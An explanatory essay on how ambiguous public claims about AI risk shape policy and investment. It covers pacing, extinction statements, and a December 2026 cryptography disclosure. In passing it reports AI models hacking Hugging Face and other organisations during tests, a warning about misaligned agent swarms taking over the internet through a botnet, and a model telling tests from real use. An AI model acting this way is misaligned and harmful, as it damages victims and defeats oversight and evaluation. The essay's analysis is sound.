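# Public claims about AI risk: how they affect policy and investment, and why their ambiguity matters

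## Who makes public claims about AI risk, and why do governments and investors listen?

Company leaders, researchers, officials and campaigners make public claims about how dangerous or harmless AI will be in open letters, essays on personal websites, summit speeches and resignation posts. Governments consider these claims when drafting laws, and investors rely partly on them when committing money, although most of the predicted events have not happened and a few, such as human extinction, could never be confirmed afterwards. Speakers also tend to leave out exactly what would happen, how likely it is or when, so two listeners can use the same statement to support opposite policies.

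An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are the damage AI already does; writers in Scientific American list wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, and discrimination in housing and health care. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2023, OpenAI, Meta and regulators were using the phrase to separate the largest and potentially riskiest models from the rest, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

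The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), defines superintelligence as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), a news agency report, sets a much lower bar, the point where AI exceeds human intelligence. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965, in which a machine designs better machines, which design better ones again, until human intelligence is far behind. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the term in September 2026 for something already under way.

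### The speakers

The heads of some companies that build frontier models warn about AI risk. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement about extinction in May 2023. IT Brew (2023) noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, also signed. Some of the sharpest warnings come from departing employees. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes a post by Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, that said humanity "may not survive this transition".

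Other people with comparable standing make reassuring claims. Yann LeCun, also a Turing laureate and then the head of AI research at Meta, did not sign the 2023 statement, and said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025).

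Critics who put present harms first think both camps focus on the wrong problems. The best-known of them work at or with the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. DAIR (2023) named exploited workers, stolen data, large amounts of synthetic media and the concentration of power as the harms that deserve attention, and held the companies that build the systems responsible. It also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the products sound more capable than they are.

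*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts the field in much the same way and compares one text from each camp: Andreessen's manifesto, DAIR's research philosophy, and a manifesto by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp treats the path of AI as more or less fixed and so narrows the policies people consider. This describes DAIR poorly, since DAIR had written in 2023 that the race to build larger systems "is not a preordained path". A larger gap is that none of the three texts comes from a company that trains frontier models, though governments and investors have most reason to consult those companies' leaders.

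Those leaders are also hard to place in a camp. In September 2024, sixteen months after signing the extinction statement, Altman wrote in an essay that humanity was at "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity". Within weeks, Amodei published a much longer essay in which he imagined the defeat of most diseases. A person can consistently believe that a technology could cure most diseases and could also kill everyone, so a speaker's camp is a poor guide to what a given sentence commits them to, and each claim needs to be classified separately.

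### Why listeners depend on them

Ministers and fund managers struggle to check these claims because the companies hold the evidence. Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that almost no one outside a few firms can see what the systems under development are capable of, and that this gives the firms unusual authority over what the technology means. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models, one of them still in internal testing, had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its own models, including an internal research model, had broken into three other organisations during tests, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Outsiders couldn't examine the unreleased models, so they had to rely largely on the companies' accounts. That September,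 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators badges, desks and company laptops, which indicates how little access outsiders had had before.

Few legislators have technical training, or many staff who do, so they usually need someone else to explain even published evidence, and that person may well work for an AI company. Barkett cites the scholar Ferretti's argument that firms won much of the control over AI governance by presenting themselves as the only actors who know enough to govern responsibly.

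Governments also listen to claims about AI risk because waiting for proof of a catastrophe would mean acting too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He points out that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Governments therefore have to decide based on forecasts, and if they act on every alarm, they will sometimes restrict something harmless. Amodei, who is urging them to hurry, also runs one of the companies they would regulate.

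Investors are in a milder version of the same position. Brown and Michael (2003) observe in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when its practical value is unproven but it still needs continued funding.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

Brown and Michael work in the sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about the future affect the present. The field's central idea, that promises turn into requirements, goes back to Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). An engineer or a company announces that something will be possible, others adopt it as a target, and after a while anyone who does not pursue it seems to be falling behind. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) took up the same dynamic in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. In Barkett's summary of their work, promising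 a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Public statements are a form of expectation-setting when they lead others to plan, spend or legislate as if a particular future will arrive.

Moore's Law is the clearest example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular interval. No law of physics requires this. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains how the forecast came to serve as a plan. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, spread across firms that cannot fully see what the others are doing. Each firm has to prepare its part long before the chip generation that needs it exists, so the firms needed a common target, and Moore's curve supplied one. Executives kept to it because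 they believed that their suppliers and competitors were doing the same. Moore said he came to accept the name once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted by Paul van Gerven in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

The forecast's own contribution is open to dispute. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that the trend was inherent in the materials and that people could have done little to speed it up. Expectations can also be badly wrong. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have studied them since 2002, notes that the early hype around a new field is often vastly out of proportion to the results.

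Moore's forecast is only partly comparable to claims about AI risk, because it had a quantity and a schedule, so anyone could count components and see whether the industry was on track. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and undefined that nobody can verify them now, even as they continue to attract money and political attention. The term mainly describes promises of transformation, but an undated warning is just as hard to check. Warnings are also harder than promises to judge afterwards, because someone who warns of a disaster usually hopes that listeners will act to prevent it. If they do, the years that follow look the same as the years after a false alarm.

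Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, and Sang-Hyun Kim defined "sociotechnical imaginaries" as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. Jasanoff and Kim at first had states in mind, and states do produce such visions of AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Barkett applies the concept to companies through a close reading of Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays, and finds that both present the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable and the author's own firm as indispensable. Barkett acknowledges that this reading cannot show that any official or investor believed the essays.

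### From 2014 to September 2026

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. The recent run of public statements began in 2014, when Stephen Hawking published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used the release of a Hollywood film to argue that creating AI might be the biggest event in human history and also the last. In their view, the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profits was doing serious research on the problem.

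One of the non-profits they named, the Future of Life Institute, organised the open letter that brought the argument to a mass audience in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This was a pause in the strict sense of a halt to training more capable models, and other AI research could continue. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Bengio.

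No pause followed. Six months later, Axios found the work "still charging ahead" and noted that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, now spoke of "slowing down" development. After a year, Aguirre (2024) conceded in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the organisers had lost their credibility with developers by "virtue signaling". DAIR called the letter fearmongering and hype but agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media. The letter's list of supporting research begins with a paper by Gebru and other critics. Amodei also saw little sense in slowing down at that stage. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports his explanation that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently on their own or to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks.

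The extinction statement came two months after the letter. It was a single sentence that listed the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it contained no specific proposals. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included philosophers, economists and legal scholars as well as AI researchers and company heads.

By early 2025, official attitudes to AI risk had changed. Vance opened his Paris speech by setting aside "AI safety", the theme of an earlier summit in the series, and said "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (Washington Examiner, *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*). A Brookings commentary that welcomed the change said policymakers in general were moving away from existential risk at the summit. Campaigners continued to press for restrictions. A call that September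 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it has drawn more than 134,000 signatures on the Future of Life Institute's website.

The warnings of September 2026 came from people closer to the technology. On 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and said that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, as Altman made clear, and is a smaller request than the one in the 2023 letter. Amodei's reason for changing his mind since 2023 was that the models could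 now do things earlier ones could not, some of which the July incidents had shown. President Trump was unpersuaded and blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

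## What makes a claim about AI risk ambiguous?

In CBN News' *Gambling with Our Lives* in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he had talked to the heads of all the leading AI companies, and that they all wanted "some guardrails" but had "very different ideas about what that looks like", so Congress should not rush. In the same article, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries cited the same executives as a reason to "take decisive action now" and slow development down. Both had heard the executives correctly, but the executives had not specified what should slow down, by how much or who would decide.

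A claim is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings that call for different decisions. Claims about AI risk tend to leave the same few points open.

### What a claim can leave open

"AI" can mean the chatbot on someone's phone or a future system that is smarter than the people who built it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, notes that many people who hear "slow down AI" think it means shutting down ChatGPT. But people could keep using ChatGPT even if a government stopped all work on more powerful models. A legislator who thinks the danger lies in products already on sale will want recalls and rules on use, while one who thinks it lies in future frontier models will want limits on training and may welcome the spread of today's products.

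Speakers are often vague about the outcome, too. Amodei once put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. If he meant extinction, governments could justify almost any expense to prevent it. If he also meant mass unemployment, part of the money should go to income support, which does nothing to stop an AI system that escapes control. The blogger Noah Smith was more specific in his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, where he saw a "substantial chance" that AI will kill most people within a decade or two "by designing superviruses". A health ministry that took this forecast seriously could start with security at biology laboratories.

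"Substantial" is still vague, and "could" is vaguer. "Could" covers both a one-in-a-thousand chance and an even chance, but the smaller one might justify monitoring and the larger one a ban. Words about timing can be just as vague. Coxon wrote that AI systems will "soon" be superhuman. A government that expects this within two years has to rely on the agencies and laws it already has, while one that expects it in 20 years has time to train inspectors and negotiate a treaty.

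It can also be unclear whether a speaker is forecasting, recommending or promising. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay behind his September call, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." "We" could be Anthropic or the whole industry. A reader who takes the sentence as a promise may decide that no law is necessary because the companies are about to slow down on their own, while a reader who takes it as a recommendation may decide that a law is needed. Amodei committed Anthropic only to letting in outside evaluators, and said that the remaining steps required coordination across the industry and between governments.

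Finally, many forecasts are conditional. They hold only if something else happens, such as no new regulation, and the condition often contains the whole policy. This can make reassurances as ambiguous as warnings. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", which leaves those choices unspecified. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes him to be implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland, who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably require a deal with China. Someone with either view could agree with Amodei's sentence.

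A claim can be uncertain without being ambiguous. Suppose an expert says that, if governments add no new rules, the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2035 is between 1% and 20%. The range is wide, but every reader knows which event the expert means, by what date and on what assumption. A minister can check whether a safety measure is worth its cost at both 1% and 20%, and if it is, the width of the range doesn't matter to the decision. Nobody can make that check with "AI may soon pose catastrophic risks". A claim with a precise number can still be ambiguous, as Amodei's 25% shows, and whether anyone should trust such numbers is a separate question.

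### An extinction statement, a resignation and two percentages

The company heads and researchers who signed the May 2023 statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement clearly specifies the outcome and makes a recommendation, but it doesn't give a probability, a date, or a policy that a government could adopt or reject. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two could both sign it honestly, since even a small chance of extinction may deserve priority.

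The statement on extinction risk from AI compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the two comparisons suggest different policies. Governments assume outbreaks will happen and prepare for pandemics with disease surveillance and vaccine research. They try to prevent nuclear war with treaties, inspectors and export controls, and some also keep large arsenals as a deterrent. Bengio, who had called for a pause two months earlier, signed the statement, and so did Altman, whose company would have had to pause. The statement was strong evidence that prominent people took extinction seriously, but it gave legislators almost no help in choosing between a research budget and a moratorium.

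Coxon's best-known claim was about other people's beliefs. When he resigned, he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." This could be true even if AI turned out to be harmless, and a regulator could check it without studying any models, by surveying employees in confidence. Coxon's evidence was what executives and senior researchers had told him in private. He did not say how many people he meant, but he can't have meant everyone building AI, because later in the thread he wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

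Coxon's sentence can be read as testimony about what goes on inside the companies, which would naturally lead to questioning their staff under oath and protecting those who speak, or as a forecast, which would lead to restricting AI. Several outlets encouraged readers to see it as a forecast. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* opened with only the second half of the sentence, so that the prediction seemed to be his own, and gave the full version further down. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* put the same fragment in its headline but attributed the belief to "many people" in its text, which is weaker than what he wrote. CBN News at first reported him as saying "within a decade", which moves the deadline from about 2030 to 2036.

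A day after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He confirmed the belief but chose a deadline about six years later than Coxon's. The outcome and date are clear, but he gave only a minimum probability and didn't say what conditions it assumed. He may have meant the risk if companies carry on as they are, which would be an argument for changing course, or the risk that remains after everyone has done their best, which would be an argument for not building the technology at all.

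Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did state a condition when he put the risk at 70% without regulation or a "coordinated slowdown", as The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports. He and Hubinger may not disagree, although a reader could easily conclude that Williams is seven times as worried, because The Week gives both figures in one sentence. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 70% without action and 2% with it, and that there is an 85% chance that governments or companies will act. Their overall estimate is about 12% (0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 2%), which fits Hubinger's "more than 10%".

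Williams's figure is more useful to a legislator than Hubinger's because it specifies the risk without regulation, but The Week doesn't report what he thinks the risk would be with regulation. If regulation would cut the risk from 70% to 5%, it would justify almost any burden it imposed, but if it would cut the risk only to 60%, the case for prohibition would be stronger than the case for regulation. "Regulation" could also mean anything from a reporting requirement to a licence for every large training run, and Williams is unlikely to expect both to work equally well.

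### Agents taking over the internet

Press reports left out most of the conditions in Amodei's warning about the internet. He based it on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision. In the September essay, he wrote that a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have caused catastrophic damage. Misalignment is the gap between what a system pursues and what its developers want. He worried that "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" in 6 to 12 months through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails".

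This worry is about what a particular kind of swarm might be able to do between March and September 2027. The resulting disaster would be one of the most expensive in history, but it would not cause extinction, and banks or insurers could plan for it.

News coverage of Amodei's warning first changed its verb and its timing. *AI Will Take Over The Internet In 12 Months* (Kumar, 2026) replaced "could" with "will". The summary above CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* has rogue agents taking over the internet "in as little as six months", which is accurate but omits the later end of the range. Daily Pakistan's *AI Could Take Over Internet in Just 6 Months* presented the earliest date as the only one. In *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, Franzen (2026) wrote "within half a year", although the headline gave the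 full range. Readers who relied on the six-month versions may dismiss Amodei's warning as false in mid-March 2027, when the period he was worried about will have only just begun.

The Indian Express kept the conditions on the swarm but left out the takeover of the internet. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* left the conditions out of its headline but quoted the whole passage. Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, for the British radio station LBC, quoted the damage figure but cut the mention of the botnet from the middle of the quotation.

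| Version | More capable swarm | Similar misalignment | Botnet | Damage in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, essay | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The Indian Express | yes | "misaligned" | yes | yes |
| Tom's Guide, article | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tom's Guide, headline | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Franzen, opening sentence | yes | implied | paraphrased | dropped |
| Anderson Morris | dropped | dropped | dropped | yes |
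| CBS News, summary | dropped | "rogue" | dropped | dropped |
| CBN News | dropped | "rogue" | dropped | dropped |
| The Week | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Broadband Breakfast | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Daily Pakistan, headline | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Kumar, headline | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |

The misalignment condition is probably the most serious omission. "Similar" means that ordinary growth in capability would be enough to make the existing fault dangerous, even if the agents' behaviour got no worse. The remedies are therefore to slow the growth or to repair the fault, and Amodei wanted to slow the growth to gain time for the repair. A reader who knows only that "rogue agents" are coming can't work this out, and might reasonably favour a different remedy, such as better antivirus software.

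The two big news agencies changed the claim in subtler ways. The Associated Press report, which Broadband Breakfast carried, said Amodei warned that all this could happen if there was no slowdown. That is a fair inference from the whole essay, but the only "if" in the passage itself is about how far the damage would grow afterwards. The AFP report in ETV Bharat left out the sentence about greater capabilities that came between his description of the July agents and the words "such a swarm". This leads readers to suppose that the same agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within a year. The obvious response to that would be to shut down one OpenAI model, whereas Amodei's claim is a reason to be careful with every company's next model.

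Amodei's own wording also has gaps, starting with the lack of a probability. He wrote "could be capable", so a 2027 without an incident would not prove him wrong, because a swarm might have the ability and never use it. Only a test of what the agents of 2027 can do on a sealed-off network would come close to settling whether he was right.

### What "pacing" means

Amodei recommended "pacing" in response, adding, to prevent a misreading, that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies would take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators would confirm it. The Business Times quoted this disclaimer, and Anderson Morris and The Indian Express both reported that he was not asking for a halt, but VentureBeat illustrated Franzen's article with an AI-generated picture of Amodei pressing a pause button. In November, Anthropic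 delayed the start of pretraining, the long first phase of building a model, by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) used the words "Halts Next Model" in its headline, though its text correctly described a delay.

Members of the public were also unsure what "pacing the frontier" meant. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the technology and policy podcast ChinaTalk, said on the show that people at synagogue had asked him about the phrase, and that his mother wondered whether to withdraw some money and hide it under a mattress.

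Better reporting would have helped only so much, because the people who use the word don't agree on what it means. In a carefully worded letter in July 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing, because society "may need the option to buy time". Mowshowitz points out that a person could sign it without believing that anyone should slow down yet. The employees' request is clear, but they leave open how dangerous AI is and don't explain what the tools would do.

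The policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what [pacing] means", so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't. He defines pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, faster when society can cope and slower when it can't, and distinguishes three mechanisms for it.

Input limits restrict the resources that go into improving AI, above all compute, the processing power used for training and research. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that the company might move some compute from research to running its products, which would have this effect. Leicht writes that such limits are easy to measure and agree to, but seem fairly easy to game. 80,000 Hours adds that engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the best American models while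 reportedly using a fraction of the compute.

Under a safety gate, a company must meet a safety standard before it develops its models further. 80,000 Hours compares this to a builder who must prove a skyscraper is sound before adding floors. The gate causes little delay if the company can immediately show that its model is safe, but it becomes a permanent halt if the company never can, whatever the gate's supporters intend. A gate is also only as reliable as its tests, and evaluators found that Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell a test from real use around half the time.

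A speed limit on AI restricts how much progress is allowed in a given period, regardless of how safe the models are. This requires someone to measure progress, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. He still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

Leicht would use all three in sequence, but they have different effects. If a company had just solved a serious safety problem, a gate would let it continue immediately, while a speed limit would still make it wait. An input limit would let it go as fast as its engineers could manage with a fixed amount of compute. When a senator promises to "support pacing", the company can't tell which of these to plan for.

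Writers even use the names of the mechanisms differently. 80,000 Hours uses "speed limit" to mean a ceiling on compute, which Leicht would class as an input limit. Freedom Bunker describes Amodei's speed limit as a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, with safety work exempt, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A company could follow these numbers and an inspector could check them. But in the November essay, Amodei lists speed limits and pacing as separate principles, whereas Leicht treats a speed limit as one way of pacing.

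The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, instead proposes pacing as an if-then rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Until then, nothing would slow down. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, holding finished models back for longer before release, which is where US regulation seems to be heading, is not pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the laboratories.

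Courts may not care much about these distinctions. The law firm Holland & Knight stresses in *AI Pacing Agreements* that Amodei proposes "pacing AI development, not halting it", but warns that a joint commitment to slow down could still look like competitors agreeing to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Companies may therefore need the government's permission to slow down together, while a company that slows down alone faces much less risk under that law.

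The word "pause", which Amodei was avoiding, also has more than one meaning. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, as a signal to China, and then negotiate an international slowdown. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by a group of researchers, proposes halting production of chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for a decade or more, while factories keep making chips that can only run approved models.

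Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but it isn't clear whether he means a one-sided pause or a worldwide one. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that he means a pause by Anthropic or the United States while China continues, and asks him to say whether he would want one that included everybody. Amodei's reasons don't make clear which he means. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which counts only against a one-sided pause. But he also says that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, which would count against a worldwide pause too.

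People also disagreed about who would lose from a slowdown. President Trump objected that it could give China an advantage. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto Romero quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the same essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Both could find support in the essay, because Amodei asks American companies to slow down and also wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

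## Why do speakers leave their claims vague, and what do they gain?

Speakers are often vague about AI risk because they don't know what will happen. Nobody has seen a superhuman AI system fail, and a researcher who expects a disaster may not know whether to expect an engineered pandemic, a war or a slow loss of control. But speakers can be specific even when they are uncertain. For example, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that keeping each new frontier model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. They describe both figures as medians with high uncertainty.

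Precise forecasts can also embarrass the people who make them. Events can refute "by 2029", but "soon" can survive for decades.

### Writing for several audiences

Vague wording makes it easier to collect signatures. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks, which included the line "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) took this to mean that organisations had only months to prepare. A hospital with three months would have to drop other work to secure its systems, while one with 18 months could wait for its next budget, and "limited" could describe either period. If the drafters had written "six months", companies that expected a year might have refused to sign. The agreement of more than 100 companies,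 many of them rivals, is good evidence that the problem is real, but the letter is a poor guide to how fast a hospital should move.

A company may also need one sentence to satisfy two audiences. In early September, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Amodei wrote in his November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A regulator can read this as a safety commitment while a shareholder reads it as a remote possibility. The sentence doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind, so outsiders couldn't tell if the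 time to stop had come. Politicians gain similar freedom by supporting "guardrails", because they can later vote for or against almost any bill.

Some speakers fear the public's reaction. In April 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would cause human extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, then complained that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", as Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. Lehane criticised both the "doomers" and the optimists who promise everyone a house on the beach, and wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for people and their families.

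That would make the message more positive but not necessarily more precise. Lehane's employer also sells the product. Someone who shares his fear of a backlash but still thinks AI could kill everyone may say only "serious risks", which alarms fewer people and tells them less. Coxon's account of executives who were franker in private fits this, although the public has only his word for what they told him.

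### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Speakers sometimes withhold details because attackers could use them. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet data secret and proves who sent it. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

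The price of Bitcoin fell by a third that week, but nearly all of the fall came before the statement. Owners prove that their bitcoins are theirs with cryptographic signatures, so doubts about cryptography raise doubts about who can spend the coins. Over the last weekend of November, rumours spread that Anthropic was about to publish research on quantum computing and encryption, and the price dipped below $58,000. On Monday, Anthropic published the research and explained that an attack would need a more powerful quantum computer than any that exists. *Bitcoin gets a respite, rallies past $60,000 as it dodges quantum threats* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the price recovered to nearly $61,000 the next day, although a rise in the stock market also helped.

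On Wednesday 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how severe the threat was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Bitcoin fell by almost 14% at one point on Thursday (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026), and by about 10% in half an hour on Friday evening.

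Rumours supplied the details that the official warnings left out. The investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to solve the relevant problems as efficiently as quantum computers. Two senior OpenAI researchers denied it, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026).

By Saturday morning the price had dropped to about $40,900. The reassurance the companies published that afternoon, London time, had little lasting effect that day. After it came out, the price rose from about $43,300 to $44,900 within 25 minutes, then slipped back to about $43,200, according to Financial Watch's *Bitcoin Recovers to $43,500 After Fall Below $41,000* (2026).

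The warnings can't explain the whole fall, either. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* that many cryptocurrency investors borrow to buy, and when the price drops quickly they have to sell to cover their loans, which pushes the price down further. Investors had also pulled a record $5.8 billion out of US Bitcoin funds in November, before any of this began.

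A bank's head of security could tell from the companies' statement that the bank should move to the post-quantum standards, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing themselves by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned. But the statement was ambiguous for people who owned Bitcoin, because the companies didn't say whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that Bitcoin uses. Owners therefore couldn't tell from it whether to sell or hold.

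The companies could have said that Bitcoin was safe, if it was. But if they did this for one system after another, attackers could infer that the remaining ones were vulnerable. Refusing to name any system avoids this, but it also worries the owners of safe systems.

Security may not have been the companies' only consideration. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their statement, the companies cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the government, at least, had a say in how vague they were.

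### Cheap talk

Speakers may have to be vague even if they know the exact truth and have no secrets to protect. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed this with what became the standard model of cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check.

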